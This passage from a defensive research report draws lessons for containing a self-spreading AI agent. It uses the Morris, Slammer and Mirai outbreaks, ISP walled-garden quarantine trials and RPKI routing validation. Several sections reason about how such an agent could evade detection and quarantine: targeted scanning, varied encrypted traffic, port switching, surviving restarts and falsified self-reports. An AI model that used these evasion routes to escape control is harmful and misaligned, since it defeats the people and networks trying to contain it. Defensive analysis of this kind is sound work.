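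| Time limit for blocking each infected machine | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 2.9 days |

The last row uses a rule from *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms* (Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2006). Under this rule, an outbreak dies out if each infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other before defenders quarantine it. In the epidemic equation, an infected machine takes an average of 1/β, or the doubling time divided by ln 2, to infect its first victim.

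Only automatic systems can meet a 12-second limit, but 2.9 days would give engineers time to investigate an alarm and contact the owner of an infected machine.

A month may still be too short to repair the vulnerable machines. According to Moore and colleagues, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw after Code Red, and thousands had not fixed it after six weeks. If operators discovered the agent only when it had infected 1,000 machines, they would have 12 days before it reached 75,000.

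### When the worm can adapt

Content blocking depends on a recognisable signature. Moore and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that if every copy of a worm looked different, content blocking would work no better than address blocking. An AI agent can vary its attacks in this way, and encryption would often hide them anyway. Content blocking would therefore probably not give operators extra time against an agent. The 2.9-day limit for address blocking still applies, because operators can block an infected machine without knowing how the agent got in.

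An agent also does not need to scan at random, and the formula β = rN/2³² fails if the agent chooses its targets. Operators could still estimate β from the observed doubling time, but the agent would be harder to detect. Ganesh and colleagues looked for failed connections, which are common when a worm tries random addresses. They excluded worms that use addresses found on infected machines, because that traffic can look normal.

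How a worm finds its targets also affects which machines most need protection. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that protecting the best-connected 10 percent of users could stop an email virus that spread through address books. To stop a virus that spread between people who had recently exchanged email, defenders would have to protect 87 percent of users.

Moore and colleagues' model also treats N, the number of vulnerable machines, as fixed. This is reasonable for a worm that uses one flaw, because N can only fall as people repair their machines. For an agent as versatile as the Toronto worm, N could rise during the outbreak as new flaws became public, and repairing one flaw might not make a machine safe. Operators might then have to keep filters in place much longer than 24 hours.

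Most of the models also assume that the worm doesn't change its behaviour when defenders block it. Ganesh and colleagues instead treated the outbreak as a game in which the worm could choose its speed. They simulated outbreaks using traffic records from a corporate network and assumed that one infection attempt in four reached a vulnerable machine. The defence stopped 90 percent of outbreaks within half an hour when infected machines made one attempt every 10 seconds, but only 40 percent when they made one every 100 seconds. When the machines shared information, the defence quarantined all infected machines within half an hour. Far fewer machines became infected, though the slowest worm still spread furthest.

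The rule that each copy must infect fewer than one other does not depend on any of these assumptions, but operators have to find almost all the copies to meet it. Suppose they blocked nine out of ten copies immediately and never found the rest. The undetected copies would keep spreading, but the agent's doubling time would rise from 2 days to 20, so growth from 1 undetected copy to 75,000 would take most of a year instead of a month.

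Leaving some paths unfiltered has a similar effect. If operators had a complete list of infected addresses but filtered only 95 percent of paths, the doubling time would rise from 2 days to about 40. An agent that concentrated on the machines it could still reach would spread faster.

False alarms would also do more harm. To keep infected machines blocked two-thirds of the time, as in Zou and colleagues' simulation, each block must last twice as long as detection takes. An operator that needed a day to detect a slow-moving agent would have to block each suspected machine for two days. If the operator could block only whole households, a false alarm would cut a family off for two days instead of interrupting one computer for ten seconds.

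## Case reports on the Morris worm and SQL Slammer

In the models, participating networks switch on their filters at a set time, but real operators first have to work out what is happening, often while their own equipment is failing. There are enough first-hand accounts of two outbreaks to follow them almost hour by hour. People fought the Morris worm in November 1988 mainly by repairing machines and unplugging them from the network, and SQL Slammer in January 2003 mainly with packet filters.

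### The Morris worm spreads overnight

In 1988 the internet was a research network of about 60,000 computers. No organisation managed all of it, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US government's auditors. Shortly after 5 pm Eastern time on 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that attacked two common makes of Unix computer. It could get in through flaws in the mail program sendmail and in finger, a program for looking up users. It could also guess passwords, and it moved between machines that let each other's users in without one.

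The worm had reached Stanford by 9 pm and Berkeley by 11 pm. By about 4 am it had infected some 1,000 computers and was clogging the network badly enough to slow its own spread. These last details come from the *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held the meeting six days later.

The Defense Communications Agency ran ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, and MILNET, which carried unclassified military traffic. Its staff monitored both networks but saw nothing odd in their usage figures when the Morris worm spread, because machines often went down and the worm's traffic looked routine. They learned of the outbreak about 12 hours after it began, when researchers at other sites contacted them.

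A mistake in the worm made users notice it much sooner. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but the check often failed, so copies piled up until the machine was too slow to use. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who describe their MIT team's view of the outbreak in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, considered this mistake critical to the worm's failure. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly better version could have stayed hidden for weeks.

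Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 began on Thursday evening, when two people at MIT told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10 percent of those at MIT. *With Microscope and Tweezers* admits that the 10 percent was "a pure guess". Journalists multiplied the two numbers, and some then reported "at least 6,000". A Harvard researcher who asked other internet users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, wrote only of "hundreds or thousands". Because the total is so uncertain, nobody can say how many infections any particular disconnection prevented.

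### Which sites disconnected

The MIT Media Lab's link to the campus network went down at 11:40 pm on Wednesday, less than seven hours after the worm's release. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California disconnected from the internet at 4:48 am Eastern time. On Thursday morning the Department of Energy advised its seven ARPANET sites to disconnect, and by noon Boston University had cut its outside links too. MIT as a whole and Berkeley stayed connected throughout.

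The largest disconnection came at 11:30 am on Thursday, when the Defense Communications Agency closed the gateways between ARPANET and MILNET, the military's part of the internet, for almost a day. But the worm had already been in MILNET for nearly 12 hours, since it entered a computer at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at 11:45 pm on Wednesday. Closing the gateways could still have prevented some new infections from outside.

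The army laboratory fared well for a different reason. Its rules required every computer to have its own defenses against attacks from the network, and the worm attacked only one or two of its machines. Even so, the laboratory did not expect to reconnect all its computers until the following Tuesday. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, a Purdue University report, Spafford wrote that the outbreak disrupted internet connections for many days, although most sites had removed the worm within two.

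Livermore's staff tried a more careful approach. They installed the first sendmail fix on one computer and reconnected it as a test. The worm had other ways in and infected the computer again. Such a test would be harder to interpret with an AI agent that can choose among many weaknesses, because a machine that survived for an hour might simply not have faced the right attack yet.

### What disconnection did to the defenders

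Many sites shut down their mail service when they learned that the worm spread through sendmail. Eichin and Rochlis called this a "serious mistake". A machine without mail could still be infected through finger or a guessed password, but its owner could no longer receive the instructions for removing the worm. Sites that relied on that machine to forward their mail also missed the instructions.

The best-documented harm from shutting down mail during the Morris worm was the delay of a warning from Andy Sudduth at Harvard. At 3:34 am on Thursday, he posted an anonymous message explaining how to protect both sendmail and finger, but it got stuck at a mail relay whose operators had shut down the mail program. Researchers at Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about 8 am, but the email in which one of them reported it went unread. The MIT team did not work it out until 6 pm, so Sudduth's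 message could have saved them more than 14 hours.

*With Microscope and Tweezers* reports that the message was delayed 20 hours at the relay and another 6 on the way to MIT. The message's time stamps, which the paper also prints, suggest a longer delay. They put its arrival at MIT at 5:59 am on Saturday, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it, and by then most of the worm was gone.

People fell back on telephones, fax machines and paper. Livermore's staff handed out memos at the laboratory's three gates as employees arrived for work. The army laboratory kept six four-line telephones in use throughout. The National Computer Security Center later recommended a bank of telephone lines to play recorded announcements and software repairs continuously, because nobody could have coordinated the response if the whole network had gone down.

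Cutting links to contain an AI agent poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. The telephone system did not depend on the internet in 1988, but today many telephone calls travel over the same networks as web traffic, and engineers' tools for controlling their routers use those networks too.

### Who wrote the cure

Keith Bostic, a programmer at Berkeley, posted the first repair for sendmail at 5:58 am on Thursday, 13 hours after the worm's release. He also advised people to rename two programs that the worm needed to assemble itself on a new machine. This worked whichever security hole the worm used, including any that nobody had discovered yet. A repair for finger followed at 10:18 pm. Meanwhile, teams at Berkeley and MIT were turning the worm back into readable code, which they finished on Friday morning. By 6 pm that day, one participant judged the worm "pretty much eliminated".

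Distributing the repairs was harder than writing them. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting advice and did not get the first repair until Thursday afternoon or evening. Nobody could check that a repair came from Berkeley or that it was not malicious.

The National Computer Security Center credited the cure to an "old boy network" of university computer scientists, not to government staff. More than 75 researchers and administrators attended its meeting on 8 November and recommended a coordination centre that people could reach at any hour. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. It became the CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of attacks and passed on warnings and repairs but had no authority over the networks. GAO still wanted a body to set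 security policy for the whole internet.

### Slammer infects almost everything in ten minutes

SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. The worm was 376 bytes long and, with its headers, fit in one 404-byte packet. An infected machine sent that packet to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

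The SQL Slammer outbreak began just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, after midnight in New York and late on Friday evening in California. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher. The worm did nothing to the files on these machines, but its traffic overwhelmed networks, disrupting part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data terminals of an emergency call centre in Washington state.

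Operators compared notes on the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list. Vig (2003) started the discussion, in *New worm / port 1434?*, with one sentence about a worm that was hitting Microsoft SQL servers. Vig wrote it at 06:32 UTC, according to the time quoted in Tancsa's reply. That was an hour after the outbreak began and more than 50 minutes after the worm had infected nearly every machine it could.

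In a reply at 06:59, Richards reported that a customer who normally sent 0.25 megabits per second had suddenly sent 70, and that the company had cut the customer off. At 07:03, Ashdown advised everyone to block the worm's port in both directions. At 07:19, Tancsa was still asking whether SQL Server was the target. In a message that Vig quoted, Mike Leber of the transit provider Hurricane Electric wrote at 08:12 that the company had temporarily blocked the port. By 10:11, Call's company had filtered the port at all its connections to other networks, but the worm still made up almost 20 percent of the traffic there. At noon in Britain, McRae had filters in place but was struggling to reach customers on a weekend.

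Some of this advice may have arrived late, as advice did in 1988. In an archive of the list kept at MIT, Ashdown's message appears 67 minutes after it was sent, and Call's more than four hours after. A message sent three days later took two minutes. The archive does not show what caused the delays. Some engineers were quicker because they belonged to private security groups, where recommendations to filter the port circulated almost immediately.

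### Why a late filter still helped

Every Slammer packet went to UDP port 1434. UDP sends data without first setting up a connection, and few people needed to reach a database through that port from elsewhere on the internet. *Analysis of the Sapphire Worm*, published by CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego, noted that the worm's packet size and port together made it easy to identify. Operators could therefore drop nearly all of its traffic with one rule on equipment they already had.

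Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that many sites began filtering within an hour. They called Slammer an ideal case for filters, yet concluded that the filters "did nothing to limit the worm's spread". Instead, the filters freed up the connections that infected machines had saturated, so that everyone else could use them again.

In March, Sean Donelan wrote on the NANOG list that large networks had blocked port 1434 to manage excessive traffic, not to protect users. He argued that blocking a port in the middle of the internet would not stop a worm because there were too many other paths. *Port 445 issues* (Antonov, 2003) quotes the passage.

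Not all large networks wanted to filter Slammer traffic. John Kristoff, who ran a university network in Chicago at the time, recalled in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that many providers saw their job as moving packets, not as being a firewall for their customers. This reluctance had a reasonable basis, since a provider that drops packets takes on responsibility for deciding which ones its customers can do without. But a few infected machines were enough to make the external connection at Kristoff's university unusable, and many large providers eventually applied temporary filters.

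### The effect on routing

Slammer disrupted the routing system by accident. Neighbouring BGP routers regularly exchange short messages to confirm that they are still connected. If a congested link loses enough of these messages, each router treats the other as unreachable and withdraws the routes that went through it. When the connection recovers, they announce the routes again, and other networks have to process every change.

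Aldridge, Karrenberg and colleagues (2003), in *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Impact on Internet Performance*, measured Slammer's effects for RIPE NCC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. BGP activity rose to between 30 and 60 times its usual level. They were also timing packets between 49 computers around the internet, and the worm slowed or interrupted about 40 percent of the 2,350 paths between them. The trouble was mostly close to particular sites, with 20 percent of the computers accounting for 86 percent of the affected paths. The worst was over between 09:00 and 10:00 UTC, around four hours after the outbreak began.

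In *Analysis of BGP Update Surge during Slammer Worm Attack*, Lad, Zhao and colleagues traced more than 6 percent of all BGP messages on the day of the attack to two networks that together announced less than 0.25 percent of the internet's prefixes. One belonged to a South Korean university. Each of its routes normally changed about 47 times a day, but changed more than 4,500 times that day.

Most of the internet nevertheless stayed reachable. *Forensic Analysis of Autonomous System Reachability* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2006) shows that networks were announcing 1,228 million addresses before the outbreak and 1,186 million at 49 minutes after it began, a fall of 3.4 percent. Two of the 13 addresses that serve the top level of the domain name system, which translates names into IP addresses, responded slowly. *Impact of MS SQL Worm on DNS Root Name Service on 25.1.2003* (Karrenberg, 2003)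 reports that one recovered after about an hour, apart from a brief relapse, and the other after about five hours.

Operators may have caused some of the damage. Herbert (2003) wrote on the security mailing list Bugtraq that night that one major network had reportedly dropped most of its connections to other networks for a while. Three days later, Bates (2003), of a small provider in Oklahoma, asked on the NANOG list how much of the routing trouble came from the worm and how much from engineers' responses to it. Bates had an emergency plan for controlling the company's equipment remotely without using the company's own network. Operators without such a plan could lose contact with the routers on which they needed to install a filter.

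### Weeks of reinfection

The Morris worm had mostly gone after two days, but Slammer was still infecting machines weeks later. In February, in another NANOG discussion, *M$SQL cleanup incentives*, Simpson complained that the infection rate had not changed in three weeks. Simpson argued that the worm no longer caused a meltdown only because many networks were still filtering it. Lewis, at a provider in Florida, had added filters after the third customer infection since the original outbreak.

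Those filters also made it easier to ignore infected machines. When Bates removed the block on port 1434, three infected systems immediately started sending the worm, one of them over a dial-up connection. Bates concluded, "If we protect the customer, the customer won't fix the problem." Sprunk reported that a hosting company had said stopping worm traffic was not in its interest because it could bill customers for the traffic.

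More than two years after the outbreak, another operator on the list found that Slammer packets arrived in the few seconds it took the company's routers to load new filters. The worm eventually died out.

In early 2023, Kristoff monitored about 300 computers around the internet for several weeks and received no copies of Slammer. Some of the filters were still in place. A query sent from port 1434 to Northwestern University's network got no reply, but the same query from port 1433 got one.

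### A port that nobody can block

That failed query also shows a small drawback of blocking port 1434. Computers pick temporary port numbers for receiving replies and occasionally pick 1434, so the filter drops a few legitimate replies. Van Beijnum objected to permanent filters for this reason and thought that filtering by port number worked only by luck. Lewis accepted the lost replies because no customer had complained or apparently even noticed.

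Most people in the discussion knew that the next worm might be harder to block. The day after the outbreak, Kaufman (2003) predicted in *Level3 routing issues?* that a worm as fast as Slammer would one day use "a port nobody wants to block". Code Red had already spread through port 80, which carried ordinary web traffic. Sprunk asked what operators would do if a similar worm used port 53, on which the domain name system depends. Lewis replied that the company would "be screwed" unless it had finished upgrading its equipment, but saw no reason to give up filters where they worked.

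Simpson wanted to filter port 1434 forever. Another operator replied by asking sarcastically whether Simpson was still filtering port 25 because of the Morris worm. Port 25 carries email, so permanently blocking it would have done far more harm than the worm. Moore, Paxson and colleagues likewise warned that filters on port 53 or 80 could disrupt more than the worm they were meant to stop.

At DePaul University, Kristoff tried a defence that did not depend on the port. Computers with 100-megabit-per-second connections could send no more than 10 megabits per second of UDP traffic to outside networks. Ordinary programs rarely needed more, but a machine infected with Slammer would hit the limit immediately, which would reveal the infection.

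### How an AI agent would differ

Slammer was easy to filter because it used a port that operators could block with little disruption, had a fixed signature, and flooded the network. An AI agent that used ordinary encrypted web traffic would have no such port or signature and would not need to flood the network. Early in the Slammer outbreak, infected machines sent an average of about 4,000 packets per second each. An agent as slow as the Toronto worm would send far fewer, so Kristoff's limit would not catch it.

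The Morris worm is the closer precedent in this respect. It could enter a machine in several ways, so fixing one flaw did not protect the machine, and its traffic looked normal to the people who monitored the network. People discovered it quickly only because a mistake in its design made it overload the computers it infected. An agent that used a household device's processor heavily might be noticed in a similar way, but someone with a slow TV box is less likely to investigate the cause than a computer scientist at Berkeley.

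Operators would have more time than they had with Slammer. If an agent's infections doubled every two days, the outbreak would grow by only about 21 percent in the 13 hours that Bostic needed to publish the first repair in 1988, and by about 53 percent in the 29 hours before the repair for finger. Both periods would start only when the agent was discovered, though.

Providers might also be able to block some of an agent's traffic with little harm to customers, such as outside connections to an open port like the one in Anthropic's test. This would close one way in, much as the first sendmail repair did. Operators could also look for machines behaving very differently from usual. Richards found the infected customer this way without knowing anything about the worm.

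Filters against an AI agent would be harder to keep in place than those against Slammer. Northwestern could leave port 1434 closed for 20 years because almost nobody missed it. A household that lost its connection would complain the same day, and its provider would need a way to get the infected device repaired before restoring service.

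## Mirai and trials of quarantine by internet providers

Some broadband providers already cut off customers whose devices are infected with malware, and researchers at Delft University of Technology have measured how well this works. Much of their evidence comes from Mirai, a worm that spread through cheap household electronics similar to the TV boxes in Anthropic's test.

### Cameras, video recorders and routers

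Mirai got into internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying factory-set passwords that owners had never changed. Each infected device searched at random for other devices to infect and received commands from a server. The people who controlled these servers mostly used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed the outbreak by monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses, so much of the traffic that reaches them comes from scanning. A quirk in the headers of Mirai's packets made them easy to recognise.

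Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. Infections doubled every 75 minutes at first, about half as fast as Code Red's. For much of September, between 200,000 and 300,000 devices were infected. Most scanned at less than 250 bytes per second, roughly 6,000 times slower than Slammer, so they were unlikely to cause the kind of congestion that had alerted engineers to that worm in 2003.

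Mirai's attacks were much more noticeable. In September it hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second. According to the Center for Internet Security's *The Mirai Botnet*, an attack on the French company OVH the same month reached 1,000 gigabits per second and came from about 145,000 devices. In October, Mirai attacked Dyn, which runs part of the domain name system.

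Mirai's source code appeared on a hacking forum at the end of September, and other people soon released their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. The new versions competed for the same devices and used other methods to infect them.

In late November, one version of Mirai began exploiting a flaw in the system that providers use to manage home routers remotely. This caused an outage among customers of the German provider Deutsche Telekom, and the number of infected devices worldwide briefly reached 600,000. That number then fell, probably in large part because Deutsche Telekom repaired the routers. A provider that manages its customers' routers can therefore sometimes fix a flaw in them, but it can't fix one in a camera that a customer bought elsewhere.

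By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 devices were still infected with Mirai. The number on Telefónica Colombia's network had fallen by 98.5 percent since September, from about 39,000 to fewer than 600. Antonakakis and colleagues suspected that some operators had acted against the worm, though the figures do not show what those operators did.

### Inside the walled garden

Access providers were in the best position to act against Mirai. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, a 2019 study by Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, found that more than 87 percent of infected addresses belonged to home broadband networks. The researchers worked with a European provider with several million customers, which quarantined infected households in a walled garden.

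Each day, the provider received a list of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation. It matched the addresses to its customers and restricted their connections. These customers could still reach 41 websites, including antivirus tools, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. If they tried to open any other site, they saw a page about the infection and how to remove it.

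This is a strict walled garden. Some providers use a "leaky" one, which blocks only destinations they know to be malicious. The strict version seems better suited to containing an AI agent, because nobody would have a complete list of the destinations its copies might contact.

Customers could leave quarantine by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, and the provider restored their connection immediately without checking. They could also ask the provider's staff to release them. Anyone who did neither got their connection back after 30 days. Customers quarantined twice within 30 days could no longer release themselves.

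The provider could not tell which device in the home had Mirai, so it told customers to find all their connected devices, change the passwords, restart the devices and reset the router.

### What quarantine added

*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) reported the first results, from 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers over six months. Mirai was the second most common infection, after the Windows malware Ramnit. After their first quarantine, 69 percent of customers stayed clean for the rest of the study. Another 4 percent cleaned their devices but caught the same malware again more than 30 days later, and the other 27 percent were still infected.

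Two-thirds of the customers released themselves from their first quarantine. Of these, 71 percent had removed the infection, close to the 75 percent among customers whom staff released. But 230 customers released themselves while still infected. If their devices had been running a copy of an AI agent, it could have started spreading again.

The 2018 study had no control group, so it could not show how many infections would have disappeared anyway. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues included one in a study of 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. They followed 97 whom the provider had quarantined in the usual way. They then randomly assigned another 123 to a walled garden with clearer instructions, an email with similar advice, or a control group that heard nothing for 14 days.

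| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden, clearer instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Control group | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Walled garden, usual instructions (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |

The 92 percent figure overstates the effect of quarantine, because 74 percent of the control group also got rid of Mirai. Quarantine added 18 percentage points. After two weeks, about 3 of the 40 customers in the walled garden were still infected, compared with 11 of the 43 in the control group. Email had no measurable effect. In interviews, only half of the customers who had received just an email remembered it.

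Quarantine also shortened the typical infection by 40 hours, which may matter more for containment. A device in a strict walled garden can't attack machines outside the home, even if its owner does nothing.

*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a second randomised trial, with 177 customers of a Dutch provider and its subsidiary. A mail server fault left only 16 people in the email group, so the trial provides little evidence about email. Among the customers who agreed to an interview, 90 percent of those in the walled garden were clean after two weeks, compared with 8 of the 11 who had received an email and 23 of the 45 in the control group.

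Customers could solve the problem without understanding it. Only 24 percent of the customers the provider notified followed all five steps in its advice, but 92 percent followed at least one. In the earlier trial, about a third of the quarantined customers ran antivirus software on their computers, though this could not remove Mirai from a camera. About 40 percent disconnected a device, which would have worked if they chose the right one.

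### Why so many infections disappeared

Mirai ran only in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removed it, and people often restart devices for other reasons. In the control group, 37 percent of infections disappeared from the monitoring data within an hour. Business customers, who probably leave more equipment on, stayed infected much longer, for a median of 198 hours.

But a restart does not change the factory-set password. When Çetin and colleagues restarted seven vulnerable devices and reconnected them to the internet, Mirai reinfected six. The router was reinfected in less than two minutes on average, and the device that lasted longest was reinfected in 47 minutes.

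The customers did much better, with only 5 of the 97 in the first part of the study showing signs of Mirai again in the following five months. Some had probably changed a password, left the device unplugged or reset a router in a way that hid the device from the internet. Those steps do not explain why most of the control group also stayed clean for at least three weeks after the trial, and the researchers admitted they had no good explanation.

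An AI agent would probably be harder to remove by accident. If it carried its own weights, it would have gigabytes of files, most likely in storage that survives a restart. Something would still have to start the program again. One device in the laboratory test still had Mirai's file after a restart, but the worm was not running. However, ordinary software and some malware can start automatically when a device is switched on.

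In *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (2022), Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues studied QSnatch, malware of this kind that infects QNAP network storage devices, survives restarts and blocks the updates that could remove it. They compared 228 customers who had QSnatch with 107 who had Mirai and 425 who had Windows malware. QSnatch infections lasted on average five times as long as Mirai infections, and 30 percent of QSnatch infections remained after 180 days.

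The provider emailed these customers and did not put them in a walled garden, so the result does not show that quarantine fails against persistent malware. Some emails also went out late because the provider was changing its systems. Even so, removing QSnatch was clearly more work. QNAP's instructions involved 84 actions, which the provider cut to nine steps. Most of the customers the researchers interviewed described themselves as technically skilled, and more than half worked in IT, so the average owner of a TV box would probably need more help.

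A short disconnection and a restart could end a Mirai infection. If an agent survived restarts, quarantine would contain the infection rather than end it, and the provider might have to isolate the household until someone replaced the device or its manufacturer released a fix.

### Closing ports and general upkeep

Providers can also try to prevent infections. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues compared broadband networks around the world between 2016 and 2020. They looked at how many devices outsiders could reach through the ports that Mirai used, and how well each network dealt with other security problems, such as misconfigured servers and other malware.

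After accounting for other factors, the researchers found no evidence that networks with fewer reachable devices had fewer Mirai infections. They suspected that newer versions of the worm had moved to other ports, and thought that infections would still have been higher if providers had left the old ports open. An AI agent could switch ports within a single outbreak.

Networks that handled other security problems well had fewer Mirai infections. This correlation may reflect richer customers or newer equipment as much as the provider's work. But it suggests that providers with staff and procedures for everyday malware would be better prepared for a new threat.

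### Quarantine for the whole internet

In 2010, Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed making quarantine a general rule. He compared infected computers to people with a contagious disease. Internet providers would isolate the computers, clean and update them, and then let them back online. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the idea in *Internet Quarantines* on his blog, Schneier on Security.

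Schneier argued that a quarantine works only if it is easy to recognise who is infected, the separation is effective, only a small part of the population needs it and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Universities and companies had met these conditions on their own networks, and many had used quarantine successfully. Schneier doubted that it would work across the whole internet. Worm writers had ignored quarantines because there were so few, he argued, but would design worms to escape them if every provider used them.

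One reader replied that escaping quarantine might be harder than Schneier feared, because providers, not infected computers, control the connection. This seems right for a strict walled garden, but controlling the connection does not help if the worm avoids detection.

Another commenter, Roland Dobbins, wrote that the American provider Qwest had been quarantining customers since 2006 based on how their machines behaved on the network. Dobbins considered this more reliable than software that inspects the computer itself, because malware in control of the computer can falsify the results. For the same reason, a provider could not trust a device's own report that it was free of an AI agent.

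Schneier also objected to the power that quarantine would give whoever ran it. Someone would have to decide which computers to isolate and hear appeals, and he did not trust a profit-making company to do it. Governments might want to cut people off for what they wrote, and film companies might want to do so for piracy. He called quarantine "an enforcement mechanism just begging to be used". He also noted that some people depend on their connection for telephone calls or a medical device. He still thought the proposal was worth considering.

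Quarantine disrupted some businesses that depended on their connection. Çetin and colleagues reported in 2018 that the quarantined customers included restaurants, shops and a small medical clinic that used home broadband. Two shop owners said they had to close until the provider restored their connection.

### Finding the infected households

The provider in the Mirai trials relied entirely on Shadowserver's list. On a typical day, the list contained only about a tenth as many infected addresses on the provider's network as the researchers saw by monitoring unused addresses. The list was this incomplete even though Mirai scanned the internet at random and its packets had a known quirk, which made it easy to detect.

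An agent that chose its targets would have little reason to contact unused addresses, so both of these sources might miss it. Providers would need another signal, such as reports from victims or the messages that copies exchange. If a provider could find and isolate only one in ten infected devices, even doing so instantly would lengthen a 2-day doubling time to only about 2.2 days.

Once a provider has a reliable signal, how quickly it acts depends on its working hours. The Dutch abuse team did not work at weekends, and the provider in the 2018 study did not quarantine anyone then. If an agent doubles every two days, a provider has about 2.9 days to isolate each copy. A copy that appeared on a Friday evening could run for most of that time before anyone returned to work. A provider that had weekend staff and received a daily list could meet the limit fairly comfortably.

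The same arrangement would be far too slow for a worm that spread like Mirai. With a doubling time of 75 minutes, the limit is about 1.8 hours, so a daily list would usually arrive after an infected device had infected several others. Only a system that continuously detected infected devices and isolated them automatically could keep up.

### From 13 households a day to thousands

The quarantines in the 2018 study averaged only about 13 per working day, but they created a lot of work. The 1,208 customers sent 2,027 emails to the abuse team and contacted the help desk 966 times, or about 2.5 contacts each. About 7 percent of customers asked for a paid technician. At 2.5 contacts per customer, a provider that quarantined 10,000 infected households would have to handle about 25,000 contacts.

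This work is probably the main cost of quarantine for each customer, and it would be higher for an infection that was hard to remove. A walled garden can also fill up. When this happened in the Mirai trials, the provider sent only an email, a measure that had no detectable effect.

In an emergency, a provider could isolate customers first and help them later. The strict walled garden would still stop the agent from spreading to other networks, but many households would spend days or weeks able to reach only a few websites. In normal conditions, 10 percent of quarantined customers complained about the disruption and 3 percent threatened to leave. Customers might be more patient during a well-known outbreak, especially if rival providers were doing the same.

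Few providers had walled gardens when these studies appeared, partly because they feared losing customers. Quarantine also mostly benefits people other than the quarantined customer, since owners of devices infected with Mirai often did not notice anything wrong. Çetin and colleagues suggested that governments might have to make providers legally responsible for dealing with infections. They noted that many countries already imposed a weaker, general duty of care.

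Quarantine could slow an outbreak even if only some providers took part. On 21 September 2016, ten networks had 44 percent of Mirai infections and 100 networks had 79 percent. Suppose an AI agent's infections had the same distribution and its copies chose targets at random. If the ten most infected networks isolated every copy immediately and the others did nothing, a doubling time of 2 days would rise to about 3.6 days. If all 100 took part, it would rise to about 9 days.

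That would give people several more weeks to repair devices, but the agent would keep spreading elsewhere. The most infected networks belonged to providers in Colombia and Vietnam. Only three of the ten most infected were among the world's 100 largest networks, so contacting only those 100 would have missed the other seven.

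## Measurements of routing controls: RPKI, route filters and blackholing

If an access provider does not isolate its infected customers, other networks can refuse the provider's routes or drop its packets. Operators built tools to do both in response to false routing announcements and floods of unwanted traffic. Researchers have measured how many networks use some of these tools and how much traffic the tools stop.

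### How RPKI checks an announcement

A network cannot check whether an announcement is genuine using BGP alone. A company can announce someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and traffic for those addresses may then go to the wrong place. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a prefix publish a signed record of which autonomous system may announce it. The holder does this through one of the five regional registries that allocate internet addresses.

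Other operators run software that downloads the records, checks the signatures and sends the results to their routers. The routers compare each announcement they receive with these results, a process called route origin validation.

Suppose the hosting company in Frankfurt, AS 64500, announces 203.0.113.0/24. The outcome depends on which records cover that prefix:

| Record for 203.0.113.0/24 | Outcome | What a validating network normally does |
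|---|---|---|
| AS 64500 may announce it | Valid | Accepts the route |
| Only AS 64511 may announce it | Invalid | Rejects the route |
| No record | Not found | Accepts the route |

If records exist for both AS 64500 and AS 64511, the announcement is valid, because one match is enough. A record also sets a maximum prefix length. If the maximum is 24 and the company announces 203.0.113.0/25, which is half of its block, the announcement is invalid even though the company holds the addresses.

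RPKI validation doesn't check the machines that use the addresses. If the TV box in Leeds were infected, its provider would still announce its address correctly, so validation would not affect its packets. RPKI therefore can't contain an AI agent that runs on ordinary infected machines. It would help only if the agent took control of a network's routers and announced someone else's addresses.

### How many networks reject invalid routes

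RPKI is still useful evidence about containment because it shows how long thousands of independent networks take to adopt a shared filter and how well the filter works when only some of them use it.

Address holders have made more progress than the networks supposed to check their records. *Routing security in APAC* (Hermoso, 2026) reports that 60.3 percent of IPv4 routes worldwide were valid in February 2026, 37.7 percent had no record and 2.0 percent were invalid. But only 26.6 percent of the locations tested by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, had validation. The share was 61.3 percent in the North American registry's region and 13.2 percent in APNIC's own.

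Later counts of valid routes vary. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) lists 67 percent of prefixes as valid in June, while the October edition, posted to a RIPE mailing list, lists 55 percent.

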